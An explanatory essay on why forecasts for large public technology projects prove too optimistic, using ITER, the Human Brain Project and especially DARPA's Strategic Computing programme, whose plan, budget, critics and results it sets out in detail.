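# Excessive optimism in large technology projects: DARPA's Strategic Computing, ITER and the Human Brain Project

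## What are the three projects, and when is a forecast too optimistic?

Governments pay for large technology projects years before anyone can see a result, so they rely mostly on applicants' forecasts of dates, costs and benefits. Many of those forecasts turn out too optimistic. Three public programmes are good cases to study because their founders publicly set dated goals and their later history is also public. Strategic Computing was an American military programme that ran from 1983 to 1993 and aimed to create machine intelligence. ITER is an international experimental fusion reactor, still under construction in southern France. The Human Brain Project, which ran from 2013 to 2023, was a European attempt to simulate the human brain in a computer.

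### The three projects

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky long-term research for the US military, funded and ran Strategic Computing. The founding plan, DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), combined research on chips, computers and AI software with three military applications: a vehicle that drives itself, an electronic assistant for pilots, and a system to help the commanders of an aircraft-carrier group manage a battle. DARPA estimated that the first five years would cost about $600 million. Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, a history that DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding, report that they never found an overall account of the program's spending. Roland eventually obtained forty-eight pages of entries through a freedom-of-information request, and they total just over $1.0 billion.

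Seven members share the cost of ITER: China, the European Union, India, Japan, Korea, Russia and the United States. The machine is a tokamak, a ring-shaped vessel in which magnets confine a gas heated to about 150 million degrees, hot enough for hydrogen nuclei to fuse. ITER's *FAQs* gives the target as 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating. ITER will not generate electricity, but it is meant to prepare for plants that do. The founding agreement took effect in 2007 and construction began in 2010. In late November 2026 crews lowered the seventh of nine sections of the reactor's core into place, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026).

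Nobody can give one reliable price for ITER. The members make about 90% of their payments as in-kind contributions, that is, in manufactured parts and buildings instead of money, and most of the governments need not publish what those parts cost them. The European share is the best guide, since the EU carries about 45% of construction. In 2017 the European Commission expected to spend €18.2 billion up to 2035, at 2017 prices, as the European Court of Auditors' *Annual report on EU joint undertakings for the 2024 financial year* (2025) records. Feore (2026), in *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global*, gives the auditors' newer estimate of the European contribution as €25.8 billion. (The two sums may not use the same prices or cover the same years, so the gap between them is only a rough measure of the increase.)

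The Human Brain Project was one of the European Commission's first two "flagship" research programmes. The Commission planned for about €1 billion over ten years, and total spending came to roughly €600 million. Henry Markram, the neuroscientist who conceived the project and first led it, had said in 2009 that scientists could build a model of the human brain within ten years. The project ended without one. It did produce digital atlases of the brain, simulation platforms and advances in neuromorphic computing (hardware modelled on nerve cells), according to the European Commission's *Human Brain Project 10 years assessment* (2024). But the Commission was assessing a programme it had paid for, and its list of results does not show how much of the original aim the project achieved.

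All three were large public projects that won funding by setting a goal with a deadline. They differ in how much of the work their founders already knew how to do. The historians Roland and Shiman illustrate this difference with the Apollo spacecraft, which had more than seven million parts. Engineers already had those parts or could readily develop them, so the hard task was integration, making separately developed components work together. In Strategic Computing, researchers still had to invent many of the components, and Roland and Shiman doubt that any plan could have fixed in advance how those components would fit together.

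ITER is much closer to Apollo. Physicists have run tokamaks since the 1950s, and they know that a larger machine, other things equal, gives more fusion power for the same heating. ITER is still a step into the unknown, because no tokamak has yet released as much fusion power as its heating systems put in. ITER cites a record ratio of 0.67 and aims for 10. The Human Brain Project was basic science, at the opposite end from Apollo. Neuroscientists did not know which details of a nerve cell a model must include to produce anything like thought or perception. If planners were too optimistic in all three cases, gaps in the science cannot be the whole explanation, because ITER's planners faced much smaller gaps.

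### Promises and forecasts

A promise is a dated public statement of what a project will deliver, made by the people who run it or ask for money for it. A forecast is a statement of what someone expects to happen, whether or not they are responsible for the result. One sentence can be both, but a promise may not be the forecast of the best-informed people available.

Robert Kahn, who conceived Strategic Computing, thought research was unpredictable and wanted to go where the results led. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, had to win over Congress, the White House and the armed services. According to Roland and Shiman, Kahn would not or could not write the detailed plan that Cooper needed, and Cooper insisted on specifying the payoff because he believed the programme would not sell otherwise. The published plan contained Cooper's military applications and time lines, so readers could learn more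 from it about what DARPA was offering than about what Kahn expected.

A promise can also describe an outcome other than the likely one. When ITER revised its schedule in 2015 and 2016, it gave December 2025 as the "best technically achievable date" for first plasma, the first low-energy test of the machine, if the members supplied the resources. Taken literally, this is a best case, which should seldom come true. But when a schedule gives a best case as a single date, it looks like an expected date, and a finance ministry may well budget for it as one.

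### Four ways a promise can fail

A forecast can be too optimistic about dates, and the size of the slip depends on the milestone. In 2024 ITER moved the end of its assembly phase from 2025 to 2035, a slip of ten years, according to Science|Business' *Changes in the scope and milestones for ITER have increased legal, technical* (2025). In the same revision, ITER also moved deuterium-tritium operation, which uses the fuel that can give large fusion power, from 2035 to 2039, a slip of four years. The slips differ because the older plan put first plasma early and left several years afterwards for installing large parts inside the vessel. Crews will now install many of those parts before the machine starts.

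Measuring a delay also requires a baseline, meaning the approved schedule and budget. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026), published in July, describes crews installing the sixth of ITER's nine core sections almost six months ahead of schedule. Under the 2016 schedule, ITER should have produced its first plasma seven months before the article appeared. Both statements are true because the baseline changed, and a project that changes its baseline often enough can nearly always point to one it is meeting.

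A forecast can be too optimistic about cost. ITER's original construction estimate, based on the 2001 design, was €5 billion and left out some labour, price increases and any reserve for surprises. Strategic Computing and the Human Brain Project had no overrun of this sort, because their sponsors set aside a sum for research and the researchers worked until the period ended. Under that arrangement, underestimating the difficulty affects what the researchers deliver rather than how much the project costs.

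A project can keep to its budget and schedule while its goal shrinks or is replaced by another. DARPA spent about a billion dollars on Strategic Computing over about ten years, much as intended, but around 1990 the program's managers gave up on machine intelligence and turned to "high performance computing", meaning very fast machines for numerical work. Funding continued under the old budget heading.

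An invented example shows how such a change can completely hide a failure. At the start of 2021, a museum promises that its staff will transcribe all 100,000 handwritten letters in its archive within five years, for €2 million. The handwriting proves difficult, and after three years the staff have finished 7,200. The director then revises the plan: the museum will photograph every letter and transcribe "a representative collection" of 12,000. The collection opens in December 2025, and the museum can truthfully report that the project finished on time and within budget. At 2,400 letters a year, though, the remaining 88,000 would take almost 37 more years. The revision may have been sensible, and historians may be glad of the photographs, but anyone judging the 2021 forecast has to compare the result with the original goal of 100,000 letters.

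Finally, a project can deliver a result that is of little use. ITER's first plasma might have been such a result even if it had come on time. According to ITER's *New baseline to prioritize robust start to exploitation*, ITER's director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, called it "symbolic" in 2024 and likened it to a test of a relatively "naked" machine. The new plan drops that milestone and begins with research on a more complete machine. This change of goal made the project look further behind schedule but probably made the project itself better, the reverse of what happened at the museum.

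Usefulness takes the longest to judge. In *Computer technology*, a 2003 review of Roland and Shiman's book in Issues in Science and Technology, John Alic noted that 90% of the parallel computers from Thinking Machines, a company DARPA supported, went to federal agencies or defence contractors. Few commercial buyers wanted them. Yet Alic thought it misleading to call Strategic Computing a failure, partly because new military systems take 15 or 20 years to reach the field and partly because there are few measures of success for a programme with such mixed aims. Alic has a point about the value of the research, but his reasons do not justify the programme's promise to deliver by a specific date.

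### A miss and a bias

Suppose a project director gives a 70% chance of finishing by 2030, and the project finishes in 2032. The director may still have judged the odds correctly, because about three in ten of the outcomes to which a good forecaster gives a 70% chance should not happen.

Suppose this director has an overconfident colleague who also gives projects a 70% chance of success, but whose projects succeed only 40% of the time. A single failure has a probability of 0.3 if the forecaster is sound and 0.6 if the forecaster is overconfident, so it is weak evidence that only doubles the odds of overconfidence. Ten projects provide much stronger evidence. If their outcomes are independent, a sound forecaster will see six or more failures about 5% of the time, and the overconfident colleague about 63% of the time.

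A failed forecast is much stronger evidence of overconfidence when the forecaster claimed to be nearly certain. Forecasts made with 99% confidence should fail about one time in a hundred. If the true chance of success is 70%, they will fail thirty times as often, so a single failure multiplies the odds that the forecaster was overconfident by thirty instead of two.

Project promises seldom come with a probability. In its 1983 plan, DARPA acknowledged "difficult challenges" and called the goals "achievable", a word that fits a 30% chance as well as a 95% one. ITER's staff do use probabilities to estimate costs, rating the uncertainty of each activity and calculating confidence levels from the ratings, but the headline milestones are single dates. Critics then have to infer from the tone how sure the planners were, and can easily infer too much.

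The three projects together are not a fair sample either, because they were chosen for having disappointed. If each had had an independent 70% chance of keeping its promise, the chance of all three failing would have been 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. That low figure would count against the forecasts if the projects had been picked before their results were known, but anyone who chooses cases after seeing the results can find three failures, however good the forecasters were. The three histories can show how a promise goes wrong, but estimating how often that happens requires a collection of projects that nobody picked for their outcome.

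Even with such a collection, an average delay does not prove bias. A five-year project can finish at most five years early, but it can be any number of years late. If five of ten such projects finish a year early, four a year late and one ten years late, the average delay is almost eleven months. Yet half the projects beat their dates, as expected if each date was meant to have even odds of being met. A better sign of bias is that most projects in the collection finish late, or most finish early.

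### Honest error, salesmanship and the outside view

Researchers who study large projects often explain a bias towards optimism in two ways. The planning fallacy is the tendency to sincerely underestimate how long one's own tasks will take, even when one knows that similar tasks have run late. Strategic misrepresentation is deliberately understating costs or overstating benefits to get a project approved, while privately holding a more realistic forecast. Either can lead to the same missed deadline, so telling them apart takes evidence of what the planners believed at the time.

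The outside view is a forecast based on the results of similar past cases, called the reference class, instead of on the plan at hand. It allows for trouble that nobody can name in advance. ITER, for example, blames part of its latest delay on the Covid-19 pandemic, which no planner in 2016 could have put into a schedule. But the time earlier projects took already includes delays from strikes, faulty parts and budget cuts that their planners had not foreseen.

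The hard part is choosing the class, especially for a project that is the first of its kind. Someone in 1983 who grouped Strategic Computing with engineering efforts like Apollo might have thought success within ten years was a reasonable bet. Grouping it with DARPA's own high-risk projects would have implied a chance of about 15%, based on Roland and Shiman's rough estimate that perhaps 85% of those projects failed.

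## What did DARPA promise in the Strategic Computing plan of 1983?

On 28 October 1983 DARPA published a plan to build, within about ten years, computers that could interpret a camera's view of a landscape, converse in English and reason like a human specialist. To support its case, DARPA described a recent conflict in which one side relied on a radar that tracked aircraft automatically. The other side owned the same model, so its pilots approached in groups of four and then scattered in four directions. The radar jittered around the middle of the group until it had lost all four aircraft. The fix was logically simple, but troops in the field could not program it into the radar, and programmers at home needed several days to write, test and send out new software.

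The planners wanted machines that could cope with this sort of surprise, and they hoped to achieve this largely through expert systems, programs that reason with if-then rules written by hand from the knowledge of human specialists. Because the rules are separate from the rest of the program, someone could in principle add one about scattering aircraft without rewriting the radar's software. But a person would still have to notice the trick and write the rule, so the method allows a faster response to a surprise but doesn't prevent it.

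### The pyramid, from the bottom up

DARPA drew the programme as a pyramid, with shared infrastructure at the bottom and military applications near the top. For the infrastructure, DARPA intended to buy 25 to 40 computers a year designed for Lisp, the main programming language of AI, and to pay manufacturers to develop one model ten times faster and another compact enough for field trials. Chip designers would send their layouts over a computer network to a factory. For whole computers with many processors, the planners wanted to cut the time from first design to assembled machine to a few months.

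The next layer was microelectronics. DARPA planned to rely mainly on silicon chips, but it also wanted pilot production lines for chips of gallium arsenide, a semiconductor that tolerates about a hundred times more radiation than silicon. Satellites with such chips might keep working through a nuclear war. DARPA admitted that the progress it expected in silicon would still not be enough for some vehicles, which needed a computer that could perform more than ten billion operations per second, fit in a few cubic feet and draw no more than a kilowatt. Those computers would need components a tenth of the current size, and the methods for making such small components were still in basic research.

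Computer architecture, the third layer, is the way processors and memory fit together. Most computers in 1983 had one processor. The planners expected better electronics to speed up such machines by at most 20 to 30% a year, which compounds to a factor of between 6 and 14 over ten years, but the vehicle's vision software alone needed a factor of at least 250. The rest had to come from parallelism, which means dividing a calculation among many processors that work at the same time. DARPA would pay for six to eight prototypes of general-purpose parallel machines, compare them on test programs and develop the best two or three, aiming for 1,000 processors. Other machines would specialise in cleaning up radar, sonar and camera data, or in the matching and inference that AI programs use. Few people had programmed parallel computers, so researchers would also have to create new languages, compilers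 and debugging tools.

The plan placed "intelligent functions" in a layer above the hardware. DARPA started with vision, speech, natural language and expert systems because it thought these were the most advanced. It hoped to turn the first three into general modules that engineers could reuse, so that a vision module from a land vehicle might later guide a cruise missile.

The three military applications, one for each service, were near the top. The Army's was an autonomous vehicle that could cross up to 50 kilometres of open country at up to 60 kilometres an hour. It would plan a route from a digital map, change the route when its sensors found an obstacle, identify targets at its destination and report back. Its computers had to fit in 6 to 15 cubic feet (170 to 425 litres).

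The pilot's associate, a program for the Air Force, would take over routine chores and advise on tactics. It had to recognise words spoken by a pilot wearing a mask, under several times normal gravity, in a cockpit where noise could reach 115 decibels. Monitoring the power, electrical and hydraulic systems alone could take several thousand rules. The planners meant to test the associate on instrumented ranges by comparing pilots' combat performance with and without it. This was a demanding test, since even a clever program would fail if it did not help pilots.

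The Navy's battle-management system would combine uncertain reports into a picture of the enemy's forces, rank guesses about the enemy's intentions, propose responses and simulate the likely result of each. Once the carrier group's commander had chosen a response, the system would write the operation plan. DARPA had a head start because the carrier USS Carl Vinson already had an expert system on board.

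### The dated targets

The planners set targets about every two years for most of the intelligent functions. The years in the table are American fiscal years, which begin the previous October.

| Component | Targets |
|---|---|
| Vehicle vision | 1986: recognise simple terrain and crudely described objects<br>1988: match landmarks with a map in simple terrain<br>1990: recognise landmarks and obstacles in complex terrain<br>1992: carry out reconnaissance in changing surroundings |
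| Vehicle speed | Finished vehicle: up to 60 km/h |
| Speech | 1986: 100 words, one known speaker, severe noise<br>1988: sentences from 1,000 words, adapting to the speaker, low noise<br>1989: connected speech from 200 words, any speaker, severe noise<br>1992: sentences from 10,000 words, any speaker, moderate noise |
| Natural language | 1986: commands and queries to a database<br>1988: paragraph-length intelligence reports on air threats<br>1990: a planning assistant that converses with its user<br>1993: a system for several users that understands streams of text |
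| Expert systems | Level in 1983: about 2,000 rules, applied at 50–100 per second<br>Vehicle: 6,500 rules at 7,000 per second<br>Battle management: 20,000 rules<br>1993: 30,000 rules at 12,000 per second, with simulations up to five times faster than real events |
| Signal processing | 1986: 1 billion operations per second<br>About 1990: 1 trillion operations per second |

The plan called for speech recognition programs to handle a hundred times as many words within six years, and to work for unfamiliar speakers. It estimated that the computing required would rise from 40 million instructions per second for the first cockpit system to 20 billion for the final one.

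Many of the figures came from scaling up laboratory results, sometimes by large factors. In one university project, a robot cart steered itself down a corridor with obstacles, but its computer needed 15 minutes for every metre. A vehicle travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers a metre in 0.06 seconds, so it would need about 15,000 times the computing speed, even if open country were as simple as a corridor.

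The estimates are not always consistent. The planners wrote that the vehicle's vision would need 10 to 100 billion instructions per second, but in describing the vision research they put the long-range requirement at a trillion. They called this a millionfold improvement, although they had just written that affordable machines reached almost 100 million operations per second, which would make it closer to ten-thousandfold. They also warned that rules per second were "for comparison purposes only", because later rules would be more complex. The numbers were rough guesses, and the dates beside them were probably no firmer.

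### Why the parts had to arrive together

DARPA's planners linked the timelines by working backwards from the applications. The vehicle's tasks determined what the vision software had to recognise by each date. The software determined how fast the computer had to run, and the computer's speed and size determined which chips it needed. Early demonstrations could use early versions of the components, but each advance in the application required advances in several components at once.

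To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a vehicle demonstration needs new vision software, a new navigation system, a parallel computer and chips compact enough to fit that computer on board. If each has an independent 80% chance of being ready on time, the chance that all four will be is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. At 90% each, it is still only about 66%. Real delays would not be independent, because a slow computer would hold up both vision and speech. This makes it more likely that everything is ready on time, but also more likely that several applications are late at once.

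The schedule left little room for such slips. The timelines ended in 1993, and the battle-management system needed both the 10,000-word speech system, due in fiscal 1992, and the full language system, due in fiscal 1993. Engineers then had to make the two work together.

DARPA did allow for some failures. Several computer designs would compete, and managers could replace an application, for example by choosing an underwater vehicle instead of the land vehicle. The planners also said that new discoveries could change their timelines. Competition protects a programme if one design fails, but it helps little if every design is too slow or too hard to program.

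A deeper difficulty, according to Roland and Shiman, is that engineers cannot easily design a vehicle around a vision system that nobody has invented. If they use existing components instead, the vehicle no longer requires new research, which was the reason for including it. A July 1983 draft had conceded that success would depend on "technological breakthroughs", which nobody can schedule. The final plan did not explain how results would pass from one layer of the pyramid to the next.

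### The budget

DARPA estimated that the plan would cost about $600 million over five years, with $50 million in the first year, $95 million in the second and $150 million in the third. Of the $295 million for those three years, 54% would go to the technology base (the chips, computers and AI software), 27% to infrastructure and only 16% to the three applications. Spending on applications would rise quickly in the late 1980s.

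The planners sized the programme partly by looking at past advances such as computer networks and personal computing. From these they estimated that a new technology needs a community of at least a hundred professionals for eight to ten years. Strategic Computing would need about ten such communities for the technology and five to ten for applications, and so about $150 million a year around its peak. This is a version of the outside view, but every case in the reference class had succeeded, so the planners could use it to estimate the cost and duration of a successful project but not the probability of success.

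### How the dates got into the plan

Robert Kahn's first draft, from September 1982, put little weight on military applications. Kahn proposed to spend between $648 million and $730 million over six years, mostly on the technology base, and expected only one or two specific applications to get far in that time. Roland and Shiman report that Kahn liked to compare research with Lewis and Clark's expedition across North America, which nobody would have needed to send if the explorers could have described in advance what they would find.

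Cooper insisted on a stated payoff partly because members of Congress and their aides, who liked the idea, wanted clear results for so much money. He also wanted a way to measure progress and to know why the right sum was $600 million and not $700 million. Kahn's second draft, in May 1983, contained three applications and many performance figures, but the applications received only $130.5 million of the $689 million for the first phase. Cooper still thought the draft was too technical to sell. While Kahn was in hospital late that summer, Cooper had Lynn Conway, a computer scientist newly arrived from Xerox, lead a team to rewrite it. When Kahn came back, he found the new version "punchy" and "inflammatory". He agreed to supply the missing timelines on condition that no author's name appeared on the plan.

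Kahn was right that nobody could know the dates, and Cooper had a fair point that a sponsor without milestones cannot tell slow progress from failure. A range of years for each target would have met both concerns fairly well, because Congress could have checked progress against it and DARPA would not have had to pretend to know the exact year.

Kahn drew up the timelines by asking researchers around the country how far their fields might get in five or ten years with enough money. They were supposed to be ambitious without promising the impossible. Such a question tends to produce best-case answers, because people are estimating what might happen and assuming the money will be there.

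For the vehicle project, at least, DARPA promised more than the specialists had forecast. Clinton Kelly, who ran the project, asked experienced vision researchers for reasonable milestones, thought their answers too conservative and added about 20%. The researchers objected strenuously, and Kelly settled on a schedule that they still thought too difficult, though he thought it too easy.

### Japan and the Reagan build-up

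In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers with human-like intelligence. Japanese firms had already overtaken American ones in memory chips, and Kahn argued in the first draft that the same could happen in AI. Edward Feigenbaum, an AI researcher at Stanford, and the writer Pamela McCorduck spread this concern in their book *The Fifth Generation* (1983). In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior congressional aide, urged Cooper to spend substantially more than the $50 million DARPA had requested for the first year.

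Cooper and Kahn had visited Japan and thought its researchers were far behind and on the wrong path, but they used the Japanese threat to help sell the programme. Japan's Fifth Generation project ended in the early 1990s, having produced working parallel computers for logical inference but not the human-like intelligence its founders had announced. Few companies wanted its software, and the ministry offered it free to anyone.

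President Reagan's increase in military spending also helped. Richard DeLauer, Cooper's superior at the Pentagon, told him early on that Reagan planned to double the defence budget in five years. The money for Strategic Computing was added to DARPA's existing computing budget, so no established research group had to lose money to it. Reagan signed the funding into law on 8 December 1983, six weeks after the date on the plan.

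### The warnings of 1984 and 1985

Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group that began as an electronic discussion at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, feared that the programme would produce "killer robots". Its members worried that a reconnaissance vehicle could be developed into a crewless tank, whose computer might not be able to tell enemies from friendly troops or children. They also doubted that AI would ever be dependable enough for such work. Severo Ornstein, a leading member, called the field "full of false promises and hype".

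The objection to autonomous weapons has little bearing on the forecasts, because it could be right even if researchers met every target. The doubt about dependability matters much more to them, because DARPA was offering AI as the way to handle situations that nobody had foreseen. The planners had a partial answer, which was that the applications would test the technology at a realistic scale and expose weaknesses hidden in the laboratory. But researchers would still have to fix those weaknesses, and the timelines did not show how long that might take.

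The critics worried most about nuclear war. Reagan had announced his missile-defence programme, soon nicknamed Star Wars, in March 1983, and DARPA's planners had written that missile defence would probably have to rely almost completely on automated systems. At a Senate hearing, two senators pressed Cooper on whether a president would have time to approve an attack on Soviet missiles just after launch. Cooper dismissed the question as hypothetical, which increased the group's distrust. Research on missile defence then moved from DARPA to a separate office, and concern about Strategic Computing gradually subsided.

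Mark Stefik, an AI researcher at Xerox, gave a milder verdict in *Strategic Computing at DARPA*, published in Communications of the ACM in 1985. He thought the plan was basically sound but perhaps overscheduled. Kahn could have accepted that criticism, since a technology base that arrives three years late is still worth having. It was more serious for Cooper's demonstrations, which were scheduled for specific dates.

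The most detailed technical warning came from a study that DARPA had paid for, the Defense Science Board's *Military Applications of New-Generation Computing Technologies* (1984). The panel, under the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, called DARPA's choice of three applications "absolutely right" but warned that no one knew exactly how to do the vision, speech understanding and battlefield assessment they required. Computer scientists could so far solve only "primitive toy problems" in those areas. The panel expected AI methods to be a bigger obstacle than faster hardware, and thought that building and debugging the huge programs would also be slow.

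The Defense Science Board showed how far the technology still had to go by comparing a typical laboratory demonstration with a life-or-death military task. The demonstration might use 10,000 items of data and 100 rules and take a day to respond, while the military task might involve ten million items and 10,000 rules and allow one second. Until recently, each rule had cost about $1,000 to build. At that price, the 20,000 rules for battle management would cost $20 million, over 40% of what DARPA had set aside for all three applications in the first three years.

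The panel's members disagreed mainly about how soon the applications could work. Two of them doubted that AI was as ready as DARPA believed: Frederick Brooks, who had led the software development for IBM's System/360 computers, and Robert Everett, president of the research company MITRE. Brooks feared that gifted young scientists would waste years on problems that were not ready to be solved. He instead recommended powerful small computers, which were already improving in the commercial market. Roland and Shiman credit him with foreseeing an important development that Strategic Computing missed. The panel reported in December 1984, when the programme had been running for a year.

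## What had Strategic Computing delivered by 1993, and why did the rest fail?

DARPA had spent $1,000,417,775.68 on Strategic Computing by the time the program ended on 30 June 1993, according to records that Roland and Shiman obtained. The money paid for fast parallel computers, large advances in speech recognition and a few expert systems that the armed services found useful. But DARPA still had no vehicle that could scout open country by itself, no pilot's associate in service, and none of the general-purpose reasoning software it had wanted for all three applications.

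### The Autonomous Land Vehicle

In August 1984 DARPA hired the aerospace company Martin Marietta to build the vehicle for $10.6 million over three and a half years. Engineers mounted a fibreglass shell about three metres high on an eight-wheeled chassis and filled the shell with racks of computers and an air conditioner. The University of Maryland supplied the vision software that found the road.

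A video camera sent red, green and blue images to a processor, which combined them to bring out the features of the scene. The vision program traced the two edges of the road, calculated points midway between them and placed the points on a three-dimensional grid. A second program compared the new points with the previous ones. If they looked plausible, it plotted a path through them, and if not, it could fall back on stored data. A third program compared the path with the vehicle's actual position, using a gyroscopic compass and odometers, and corrected the steering and speed. The processing was so slow that the vehicle drove beyond the stretch of road the software had analysed, so part of each path was a guess.

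In the first demonstration, near Denver in May 1985, the vehicle covered 1,016 metres in 1,060 seconds. That is about 3.5 kilometres an hour, slower than most people walk. It steered by sight for 870 metres, or 86% of the way, when the rules required 75%. In November 1985, now with a laser scanner to measure distances, it had to drive at 10 kilometres an hour on a straight road, take a sharp bend at 3, stop at a junction, turn round and drive back, all without falling back on stored data. It passed, though it often behaved erratically. The June 1986 demonstration went so well that DARPA staged another for the press. In November 1987 the vehicle averaged 14 kilometres an hour, reached 20, and steered around plastic dustbins at up to 8. (Roland and Shiman give no speed for June 1986, and a distance only for the first run.)

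The most impressive result came between demonstrations. In the summer of 1987, a team from Hughes, another contractor, had the vehicle plan its own cross-country route from a digital map and drive it, avoiding gullies, bushes and rocks. No autonomous vehicle had done this before. The vehicle was still much slower than DARPA's target of 60 kilometres an hour for the finished machine.

The vision software's extreme sensitivity to light and road conditions was a bigger problem than speed. The software could distinguish tarmac from the dirt beside it until heavy vehicles tracked dirt onto the tarmac. Low autumn sun glittering on pebbles in the surface confused it, as did shadows and asphalt repairs. Maryland's researchers also found that no single method worked on every road. Their first, which had worked in the laboratory, sometimes produced a road that folded back underneath itself. The second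 was fast because it assumed flat ground, but that made it useless on hills. The third could handle hills but not bends. The fourth could handle both but ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers, and faster computers would have fixed that without fixing the problem with shadows.

DARPA had intended the vehicle to double as a test bed for vision researchers' programs, but preparing demonstrations took most of the time. In late 1984 the agency added the May 1985 demonstration, six months before the one originally planned as the first. Some of the vision researchers did not have contracts until that August, so Martin Marietta had to use whatever equipment and software it could get immediately. Its engineers ran more than 400 tests in the two months before one demonstration. Outsiders could not easily send in their programs because the company's computers did not run Unix, the standard operating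 system at universities, and were not connected to ARPANET, DARPA's computer network.

The engineers also had reason to avoid risky methods, because a public failure could have damaged support for the whole programme. They concentrated on whatever the next demonstration required. One obstacle-avoidance program worked only on roads, so its developers could not test it in a car park. Chuck Thorpe, who led road-following research at Carnegie Mellon University, feared that the demonstrations would undermine the programme's scientific goals. His group got its own test vehicle, a converted Chevrolet van called Navlab, which at first moved at ten centimetres a second. Few people outside the field were watching it, so the researchers could try ideas that might not work.

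On 6 November 1987, the day after the last demonstration, a panel of DARPA officials and researchers visited the Denver site. Takeo Kanade, a vision specialist at Carnegie Mellon, praised the engineers but called the project "too much demo-driven". DARPA dropped the remaining milestones and offered the vehicle to researchers as a test bed, but few came. The project had already cost more than $13 million, and the test bed alone would cost another $3 million to $4 million a year. The army, the intended customer, had no requirement for a robot scout. One officer complained that the vehicle was huge, slow and painted white, which would make it an easy target. DARPA cancelled the project in April 1988.

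Cooper had expected the applications to pull new technology out of the laboratories. Some of that technology reached the vehicle, including a path planner and an obstacle detector from Carnegie Mellon in 1986. But Roland and Shiman think that, on the whole, the project stifled new technology and used up money that DARPA could have spent on research.

### The Pilot's Associate and battle management

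The Air Force was much keener on its application than the army was. Its laboratory in Ohio supervised the Pilot's Associate, and two industrial teams, led by Lockheed and McDonnell Aircraft, competed to build it. DARPA paid the teams $22 million in total. Both companies also put in their own money because they hoped the work would help them win the contract for the next fighter aircraft.

The design used five expert systems. One monitored the aircraft's condition, one assessed the situation outside, one planned the mission, one advised on tactics and one communicated with the pilot. They had to work together because the output of one could change what another had to do. For instance, a stuck fuel valve might reduce the aircraft's range, so the mission planner would have to find a new route, and the pilot would need to know why.

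In March 1988 Lockheed's version dealt with just such a valve in a simulated cockpit. It also drew up a new mission plan, advised the pilot on evasive action and released flares. The computers needed 180 minutes to work through 30 minutes of flight, so they were six times too slow. According to a history of the three applications by the Good Science Project, nobody regarded this as behind schedule. Much of the software was not yet running on the fastest machines available, and the planners expected to move it to parallel computers in about 1990. If computing speed doubled every two years, it would increase sixfold in just over five years, so waiting for better hardware was a reasonable plan. (McDonnell's version did poorly.)

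Soon afterwards DARPA told the Air Force to stop experimenting and to produce a system for an existing aircraft, using existing computers. A presidential commission on defence management had recommended in 1986 that DARPA build more prototypes for the armed forces, and political pressure for visible results was growing. To gain speed, Lockheed's engineers gave up their flexible software design for a more conservative one. Officially, the final demonstration in June 1992 was an "unqualified success". Carl Lizza, an Air Force officer who managed much of the project, thought the cockpit displays were "anything but intelligent or intuitive". No pilot's associate entered service in the 1990s.

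The navy got the most use out of Strategic Computing. At the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Pearl Harbor, the developers set up a test room that received the same data as the operations staff but could not interfere with real operations. Naval officers tried each version and told the developers what to change. The first of five planned expert systems arrived in June 1986. It tracked which ships were ready for duty and helped the staff reassign them. By 1987 it took 90 minutes to do tasks that had taken the staff 15 hours. Officers could ask it questions in English, with a vocabulary of about 5,000 words.

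A second system compared the strength of American and hostile forces. Roland and Shiman name only these two as fully operational by the late 1980s. The other three were for simulating campaigns, writing operation plans and devising strategy for a whole region. So the navy got a good deal of help tracking its ships, a job with clear rules and reliable records, but much less with the harder job of reasoning about what an enemy might do.

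Carnegie Mellon developed a separate system for the carrier Carl Vinson, which showed promise on a six-month tour but could not keep up with events in real time. The researchers had no security clearance, so they tested their work on invented data. Navy staff added the secret information and removed it before sending the system back for its next upgrade. The researchers never saw how the navy was using the system. The navy still liked the method of starting with a simple prototype and improving it gradually, and Roland and Shiman suggest that this method may have been the programme's most important contribution to the service.

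### The generic expert system

All three applications depended on expert systems. To avoid building each one from scratch, DARPA hoped to reuse the inference engine, the part that applies the rules to a particular case. In the 1970s researchers at Stanford University had removed the medical rules from MYCIN, a program for diagnosing illness, and kept the rest as a "shell" for rules about other subjects. DARPA wanted a far more capable shell that would reason with uncertain information, compare several hypothetical situations, make plans, explain its conclusions and work with other programs. Roland and Shiman call this goal the "generic expert system".

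In 1984 DARPA gave the job to two small companies in northern California, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp. Both had ties to Edward Feigenbaum, whose group at Stanford had built the first expert systems. Teknowledge received $1.8 million for two years, and IntelliCorp received $1.3 million. Both made enough progress for DARPA to renew their contracts.

Teknowledge tried to make separately written reasoning programs work together on any computer. Its product, ABE, arrived late and fell well short of that aim. Developers used it to prototype one of the navy's systems and to assemble the Pilot's Associate, but Teknowledge could not sell it commercially. The company had written it in Lisp, and customers such as General Motors wanted software in C, a more common language. At IntelliCorp, the head of research left in October 1987. The remaining researchers each worked on their own part of the shell,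 and nobody made the parts fit together. Both companies went back to building expert systems for one customer at a time.

DARPA had hoped that faster computers would make expert systems with 30,000 rules possible, up from about 2,000 in 1983. The faster computers arrived, but they only sped up applying the rules, and writing them was the slow part. MYCIN's developers had needed 20 person-years to write 475 rules, or about 24 rules per person per year. At that rate, 250 people would need five years to write 30,000. A good expert-system shell saves its users from writing a new inference engine, but they still have to get the rules from specialists.

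Large collections of rules are also harder to keep consistent, because any new rule may conflict with any old one. A system with 2,000 rules has about two million pairs that could conflict, and a system with 30,000 has about 450 million.

Searching through the rules raises another difficulty. If ten rules could apply at every step of an argument, there would be a hundred possible chains of two steps and a million of six. A computer 200 times faster, roughly the increase DARPA planned, could examine chains only two or three steps longer in the same time. Human experts avoid most of this search because they can tell which lines of thought are worth following, but to give a program that skill, someone has to write it down as more rules.

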